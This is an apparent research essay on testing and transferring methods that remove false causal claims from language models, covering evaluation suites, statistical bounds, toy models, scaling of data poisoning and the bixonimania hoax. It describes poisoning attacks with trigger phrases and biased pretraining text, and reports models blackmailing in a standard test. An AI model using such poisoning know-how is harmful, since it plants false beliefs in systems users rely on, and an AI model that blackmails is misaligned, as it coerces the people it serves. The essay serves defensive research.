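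| Mechanism | How could a copper bracelet trigger a migraine? | No known way, and no invented one |
| Rival cause | Why do so many of the shop's staff get migraines? | The flickering lights |
| Retained correlation | Do bracelet wearers in the town get more migraines than other people? | Yes |
| Neighbouring facts | Can copper stain skin? Do people buy copper bracelets for headaches? | The same correct answers as before the repair |
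| Downstream decision | The shop can afford one change to reduce headaches. What should it do? | Replace the lights |
| Probe | Does a linear probe classify the claim as false? | Yes, as clearly as it does for similar claims that the model never learned |
| Relearning | Does a little training on related text bring the claim back? | No more than in the control |
| Matched control | Run the other tests on a model that read the truth in place of the false claim | About the same results from both models |

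The suite includes the reversed question, which starts from migraines and asks for their causes, because Meng and colleagues found that an edit in one direction can leave the other unchanged. If people with migraines in fact buy bracelets as a remedy, the suite also needs a separate question about whether migraines lead people to wear bracelets. The correct answers about the lights would then change too, but the correct answer about taking bracelets off would stay the same.

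Intervention and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse. The intervention question is about what would happen to the staff in future, whereas the counterfactual is about a migraine that Anna has already had. With the invented numbers, we can ask a harder counterfactual question, which is whether she would have had that migraine without the lights. Of 100 staff, 30 get migraines, and about 10 would have got them anyway. If the lights never prevent a migraine, they are responsible for about 20 of the 30, so the best answer is "probably not". A model that has only learned to deny every claim about bracelets can't work this out.

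The questions should name the shop without mentioning its lights, since the model could otherwise take the answer from the prompt. Leaving out the lights only works if the repair taught the model the story. The developer should also write the questions before the repair and keep them out of the repair's training text, because unlearning in the SciUnlearn tests often changed little beyond the answers to the training questions.

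Some questions should be plain requests for advice, and others should be part of a task like the pharmacist's leaflet. A few conversations should also argue for the claim, as in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. Graders should record whether each answer is right, repeats the old claim, makes some other error or is unusable, because the retrained models in the capital game would have passed a test that only counted choices of the false capital.

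A general benchmark can't replace the questions about neighbouring facts. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then gave the wrong location in all 12 of their probes. Of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, six mention the spleen and two ask where it is, and the model got both right.

The matched control should go through every stage, including the repair. In another experiment, a Llama model trained only on true statements answered all 12 factual questions correctly, but then gave no valid answer to any of 768 questions that asked it to choose between A and B. If the researchers had tested only a model trained on false statements, they might have blamed this failure on the falsehoods. For some experiments, they also trained a second clean model with a different random seed, which shows how much two models differ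 when neither has learned anything false.

A matched control is easy to make when a researcher has injected the claim. When the claim is a rumour from a large training corpus, retraining from scratch isn't practical, so the developer can instead compare the bracelet claim with similar claims the model never learned, such as one about silver anklets and hay fever. This is a weaker control because the claims may differ in other ways.

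### How much a pass proves

Suppose the model passes all 12 of a set of independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹². The largest failure rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of a perfect score comes from setting the two equal:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 12, this gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, so a model that gives bad advice about bracelets in one conversation out of five could still pass. With no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, or about 5% for 60 tests and 1% for 300. One failure in 60 tests raises it from about 5% to 7.7%.

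These figures assume that the tests are independent, and paraphrases are not. A model that answers "Do copper bracelets cause migraines?" correctly will usually also get "Can wearing a copper bracelet give you a migraine?" right. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of tests:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of paraphrases of each question, and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 12 questions in five wordings each, n is 60. If ρ is 0.8, the effective number is about 14, and the bound is 19%. New situations, with different people, tasks and reasons for asking, give more information than rewordings of the old ones.

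The bound also applies only to the kinds of question the suite sampled. Three hundred direct questions with no failures would be little evidence about the leaflet or the shop's budget, as the gap between probes and decisions in the capital game shows. A developer who wants a separate 5% bound for interventions, mechanisms and decisions needs about 60 independent questions of each kind. If the control also fails some of them, the developer should compare the two failure rates, which takes even more questions.

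This calculation applies less well to probing and relearning. Sixty wordings of the bracelet claim still give a probe only one claim to classify, and 60 questions asked after relearning test only one run. Measuring how much both results vary by chance requires comparison claims and repeated runs.

A claim about a repair method needs more evidence than a claim about one repaired model. The 825 boards in the correction study came from three training runs, in which the effect ranged from −27 to −72 points. If a method removes a false claim in three runs out of three, the same formula with n = 3 gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate. Asking the same three models more questions would not lower that bound.

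## Whether small-model results carry over to production models

Suppose a method removes the bracelet claim from a model with 7 billion parameters, and the repaired model passes every test in the suite. A company with a much larger assistant wants to use the same method. It can expect the same result if four premises hold:

1. The large model stores the claim in the same way as the small one.
2. The method changes that store in the large model too.
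3. The suite would reveal a failure in the large model.
4. The large model has no second route to the claim, such as its broader training text, its training as an assistant or a web search.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If the four premises were independent and each were 80% likely to be true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true.

The company has to infer from small-model results because the removal experiments by Paul and colleagues and by Makovska and Fletcher used models with only about 7 to 12 billion parameters. It isn't clear whether any laboratory has published a test of claim removal on one of its own production models. Laboratories do use synthetic documents to instil values in production models (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*), but adding a value is a different task from removing a claim.

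### What toy models can show

A researcher who invents a small world and trains a model on it can list every answer that removing a false causal claim should change. Nobody can make that list for a production model, because nobody knows everything it has learned about a subject such as migraines.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* uses an invented world of 2,048 numbered entities, arranged around three circles in a different random order on each. For each circle, the training text included which entities were one to four places away in either direction, making 24 relations in all. In a two-layer transformer trained on this text, the internal vectors for the entities formed rings that matched the circles.

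If an edit gives an entity a new neighbour, the facts about entities two, three and four places away must also change, while the other two circles should stay the same. The researchers could check all of this. With real facts, it's hard even to say what the right result would be. In their example, an edit makes Reggie Miller the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan, and it's unclear whether the model should then conclude that Miller played for Chicago.

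ROME edits distorted the rings, sometimes completely, and the model got worse at recalling and combining facts that the edit should have left alone. This happened whether the edit corrected the model's own mistake or inserted a falsehood. The damage grew with the distance between the old and new answers on the ring. Editing facts about the days of the week, which also form a ring, caused similar distortion in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. The causes of migraines don't have such a simple arrangement, so it's unclear how to predict from these results which corrections would do the most damage.

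Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, used toy models to test which deletions are most harmful. They generated two sets of facts about 200 entities and 50 relations. The entities in one set had similar numbers of connections, while in the other a few entities had far more than the rest, as famous people and places do in real text. They trained models with 6, 12 and 24 layers until the models knew about 99% of the facts, then used ROME to delete single facts by replacing the object with a special entity that meant "deleted". An editor could try the same method on a false cause that has no replacement.

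In the uneven world, deleting a fact about a well-connected entity did more damage to the model's other knowledge, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99, compared with 0.21 to 0.30 in the even world. The worst single deletion lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points and the average was below 0.1, although the paper's title calls the side effects catastrophic. The worst case grew with depth, from 0.60 points with 6 layers to 1.13 with 24. If well-connected causes are also riskier to edit, a correction about ice cream is riskier than one about copper bracelets, because far more facts involve ice cream.

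The toy model most directly relevant to storage explains why linear probes can separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of statements. In 99% of the pairs both statements were true, and in the rest both had random answers. When the first statement is false, the second answer is therefore unpredictable, so a model predicts better if it encodes whether the first statement is true.

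The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500. By then the layer was comparing what it had memorised with what the text stated. With all coefficients set to 1, it adds this to the running total:

ζ = (recalled answer − stated answer) + (subject that fits the stated answer − stated subject)

Each term is a separate vector of length 1. If the statement is true, both brackets cancel and ζ is zero. If it is false, four different vectors remain and ζ has length √4 = 2. The next step divides the total by its length. The total is shorter when the statement is true, so the model's other signals are relatively strong after the division and its next prediction is more confident.

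Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Llama 3 8B. A probe separated true from false statements about people's languages with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Putting two false sentences before the test sentence, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable. Steering the activations towards "true" made it more probable again. But they think it unlikely that real models compute truth the way their toy model does. A method that changes particular weights depends on the mechanism, so it may not carry over even though the pattern did.

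### Learning a claim at different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied an attack in which a trigger phrase makes the model write gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that larger models were no harder to poison this way, even though the poisoned documents were a smaller share of their training text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

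Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more complex behaviours. A false claim about the causes of migraines also has to compete with plenty of text giving the real causes, whereas no other text shows what should follow a trigger phrase. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, the outcome depended on the balance between true and false statements on a topic. A fixed number of documents may therefore be enough to teach a model an obscure rumour, as with the trigger, but may not be enough for a widely discussed one.

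Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage to a model's general quality, measured by how much worse it predicts clean text. If ε is the corrupted share of the training text, the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

A standard smooth model of training would give a = 2, so that halving the corrupted share cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme training examples could produce such exponents. Both C and a rose with model size, so the curves for a small and a large model cross at

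ε = (C_small / C_large)^(1/(a_large − a_small))

If the fitted curves extend that far, bad text harms the larger model more than the smaller one above this share and less below it, so whether larger models are more sensitive to bad text depends on the amount. The theory can't predict whether a model will learn a particular false claim, because a model can learn one with hardly any change in its general quality.

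A learned brand preference is closer to a false belief. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text, a small share of which favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then gave the models ordinary assistant training without biased text. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

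The doses were shares of the training text, so larger models were trained on more biased text in total. However, readers can use the published sizes and shares to find models trained on about the same amount of biased text.

| Biased text read | Model size | Shift before assistant training | Shift after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 260,000 tokens | 65 million | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
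| About 280,000 tokens | 709 million | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| About 2.6 million tokens | 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| About 2.8 million tokens | 709 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

Before assistant training, the preferences of two models trained on similar amounts of biased text shifted by similar amounts, although one model was eleven times the size of the other. This fits Souly and colleagues' result and extends it from a trigger to something like an opinion. It doesn't show where the models store the preference, and other errors do change with size. For example, the post hoc fallacy was more common in larger Llama 2 models.

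### What assistant training does to a claim

After assistant training, the two largest models kept much less of their shift than the smallest did. At the highest dose, 0.1% of the training text, the smallest kept about 40% and the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At the lowest dose, the smallest kept 60% and the two largest kept 14% and 21%. The table shows that this isn't just because the larger models had read more biased text. But with only 20 test items for each pair of companies, the difference between the two largest models is probably noise.

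The scores come from prompts in the assistant's chat format, which the extra training also used, so Graf and colleagues can't tell whether that training removed the preference for Citroën or only suppressed it. The preference is also vaguer than a claim about what causes migraines. For both reasons, the scores don't establish that a large production model loses most false claims by itself.

Nutter and colleagues provide evidence that assistant training leaves much of a model's store of facts in place. Researchers usually implant false facts by running SDF on a finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues ran it on the base model, before any assistant training, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. They call this grafting:

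θ_grafted = θ_assistant + (θ_base after SDF − θ_base)

The test used five false facts in Qwen3-14B. The table's last column is the average probability the model gives to real things being real, minus the average probability it gives to made-up things being real. The row for SDF stopped early allows a comparison between models that believe the false facts about equally.

| Model | Belief in the false facts | General ability | Gap between real and made-up things |
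|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| SDF on the assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| SDF on the assistant, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

The grafted facts worked in a model whose weights had changed a great deal since the base version, so assistant training can't have completely rearranged the relevant weights. In OLMo 3 32B, a change learned before assistant training also worked on every later version of the model. The largest test, on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered only one behaviour (concern for animal welfare) and one training run. All of these experiments add something to a model, but if corrections can move between versions in the same way, a developer could train a repair once on the base model and reuse it. That is a guess.

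The same paper gives a reason to doubt that implanted claims resemble natural ones. A production model learns a rumour before its assistant training, whereas claims are usually implanted afterwards. Nutter and colleagues compared the two orders in a version of Qwen3-14B, using documents about an AI concerned about animal welfare.

Both models were about 95% confident that the invented entities in the documents were real. The model trained in the natural order scored 46 out of 100 for the behaviour, compared with 66 for the other model. Its confidence that other made-up things were real rose by only 5 points, compared with roughly 30 for the other model. It also scored 92% on school mathematics problems, while the other model fell to 3%. Most experiments on belief depth use the other model's training order, so the claims in them may be easier to notice and have more side effects than a rumour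 learned from the web.

Assistant training can weaken a repair as well as a false claim. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about good values. Before assistant training, it never blackmailed anyone in a standard test, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After the first stage of assistant training, the rate was 31.5% for the model trained on values and 37% for the comparison model. Although this experiment involved values rather than facts, the result is a good reason to test a repaired model after its last stage of training.

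### Whether the method still works

Differences other than size also matter. In the SciUnlearn tests, NPO with a retain term lowered Llama 3 8B's score on one set of medical questions by 45 points but OLMo 3 7B's by only 11, though the choice of settings may explain part of the difference. If a method has such different effects on two models of about the same size, a result from either is a poor guide to a model many times larger. Tools for reversing ROME edits also worked less well on newer models than on GPT-2 XL.

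The strength at which a change needs to be applied can also differ. Nutter and colleagues trained models on conversations containing bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Training the assistant directly made 15% of its answers misaligned. When they trained the base model and added the resulting change to the assistant, the rate was 0.13%. Multiplying that change by three raised the rate to 15.8%. Testing only the normal strength would have suggested that the effect doesn't transfer.

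A developer who repairs a large model with settings copied from a small one could wrongly conclude that the method fails when it only needs a different learning rate. The opposite error is to try many settings on the large model and report the best one. This shows that some setting passes the test suite, which is a weaker result than passing without tuning on the suite.

### Bixonimania and the second route

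A false causal claim can reach users even if it isn't in the model's weights. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team published only two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review) about it, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Public chatbots soon treated the disease as real. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light and advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and the answer engine Perplexity said that one person in 90,000 had it.

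Accounts of the bixonimania case often blame training data. Osmanovic Thunström does so in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, although she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Paul and colleagues use the case as an example of false knowledge persisting in models.

The dates suggest that at least the first answers came from web search. The blog posts appeared in March 2024 and the preprints in late April and early May, according to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot was already describing the disease as real on 13 April, only weeks after the blog posts and before either preprint, according to *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a released model, whereas Copilot and Perplexity can search the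 web while they answer.

The small number of documents supports the same conclusion, since four is far below the 100 that failed to implant a trigger in any of Souly and colleagues' models. This comparison is rough, because learning a trigger differs from learning about a disease, other websites may have copied the posts, and ten exposures could leave a lasting trace in Sun and colleagues' finetuning experiments.

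Asking the same chatbots with web search switched off would have settled the question, but Osmanovic Thunström describes no such test in the interview. Later models could also have learned the claim in training, since a peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints before the journal retracted the article. About a month after the hoax made the news in April 2026, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times columnist that it didn't recognise the term, which is a small piece of evidence that later models hadn't learned the claim.

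If the claim came from search, editing the weights of Copilot's model in April 2024 would have achieved very little, because the next search would have brought the claim back. Microsoft would have had to change the search results or how much the model relied on them. A company that gets complaints about what its assistant says about copper bracelets should therefore test the assistant with search on and off before choosing a repair.

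### Whether the suite would notice

Bixonimania also shows how a short test can miss a false cause. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens, so a test with one question per symptom would have missed the error.

Tests that work on one kind of model can be unreliable on another. Nutter and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to something being real by having it complete sentences about that thing. The unmodified instruction version of OLMo 3 32B assigned things that exist a 94% probability of being real, while the unmodified reasoning version assigned them 77%. The researchers suspect that the chat format caused the difference. A developer who used this test only on the reasoning version might have mistaken its lower score for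 a sign of damage.

A probe trained before a repair may also be less accurate on the repaired model. Nutter and colleagues trained probes on the original Qwen3-14B to tell real things from fictional ones, then applied them to models that had since been through SDF. The probes' AUROC fell from 84% to 75% after grafting and to 65% after SDF on the assistant.

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model raises a more basic worry about probes. In its training text, the "true" answer for a subject was the most frequent one. If production models learn truth in a similar way, a probe may classify a false cause as true because many websites repeat it. Testing the probe on an injected claim that little other text supports wouldn't reveal this weakness. The toy model's results with misleading context also suggest asking about bracelets after a few unrelated false statements, to see whether the model returns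 to the old claim.

Size alone doesn't predict how a false fact will affect decisions, either. In the capital game, two poisoned models with 9 billion parameters chose the false capital at quite different rates.

### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would apply one repair method to one false claim in a series of models that differ only in size. The claim could be that copper bracelets cause migraines, when the true cause is the shop's flickering lights. The method could be finetuning on varied texts that give the true cause. The models might have 1, 3, 10, 30 and 300 billion parameters, with the same design, kinds of training text and assistant training.

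At each size, the researchers would train one model on documents that assume the false claim and a matched control on documents that give the true cause. They would use the same number of documents at every size and add them before assistant training, which is also when models learn real rumours. They would then repair a copy of each model, keep the original unrepaired, and repeat the whole experiment with at least three random seeds.

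Let F be the share of suite answers that assert the false claim or act on it. The fraction of the claim that survives the repair is

r = (F_false,repaired − F_true,repaired) / (F_false,unrepaired − F_true,unrepaired)

Suppose F is 62% in the model trained on the false documents before repair and 2% in its control. If the repair lowers the first figure to 8% and leaves the second at 2%, r is (8 − 2)/(62 − 2), or 10%. If the denominator is close to zero, the model never learned the claim and the repair had nothing to remove. The researchers should decide in advance how large the denominator has to be, perhaps 30 percentage points.

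They would then fit a curve to r for the four smaller sizes and publish a prediction of r for the largest, with a margin of error, before training it. They would also set the rule for choosing the learning rate in advance, so that nobody could keep tuning the largest model until its r matched the prediction.

Graf and colleagues' figures can be used to try this extrapolation on a small scale. At the highest dose, their three smallest models kept 40%, 28% and 25% of the shift after assistant training. A straight line fitted to these figures against the logarithm of model size predicts 13% for the model with 709 million parameters and 6% for the one with 1.3 billion. The measured values were 4% and 14%. Both were low, as predicted, but each prediction was off by about eight points, and the larger model kept more of the shift than the smaller one, not less. The line also predicts a negative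 fraction for any model above about 2.3 billion parameters. The real experiment would need a curve that can't fall below zero, and enough repeated runs to show how much r varies by chance.

A single prediction for r wouldn't show why a repair had failed, so each premise needs its own check.

| Premise | Check on the largest model | Result that would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| It stores the claim in the same way | Reset the trained weights a few layers at a time, at the same relative depths as in the small models | The claim depends on a different part of the network |
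| The method changes that store | Train the repaired model briefly on related text that doesn't mention the claim | The claim returns more often than in the control |
| The suite would reveal a failure | Give the repaired model and its control to testers who don't know which is which | The testers find the claim in a model that passed the suite |
| There is no second route | Run the suite with web search on and off | The claim appears only when search is on |

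The testers should get more time and freedom than the suite allows, including long conversations and real tasks. If they can't tell the repaired model from its control, that is better evidence than good answers to another hundred prepared questions, because the suite may lack a whole kind of question.

Training the largest model several times would be expensive, but grafting might reduce the cost by letting researchers reuse one round of assistant training. They would first have to check on the smaller models that the repair affects grafted claims the same way as claims learned in the natural order. A laboratory could also run the last step on an unreleased copy of a production model, which outsiders can't do, and publish its prediction and result without the weights.
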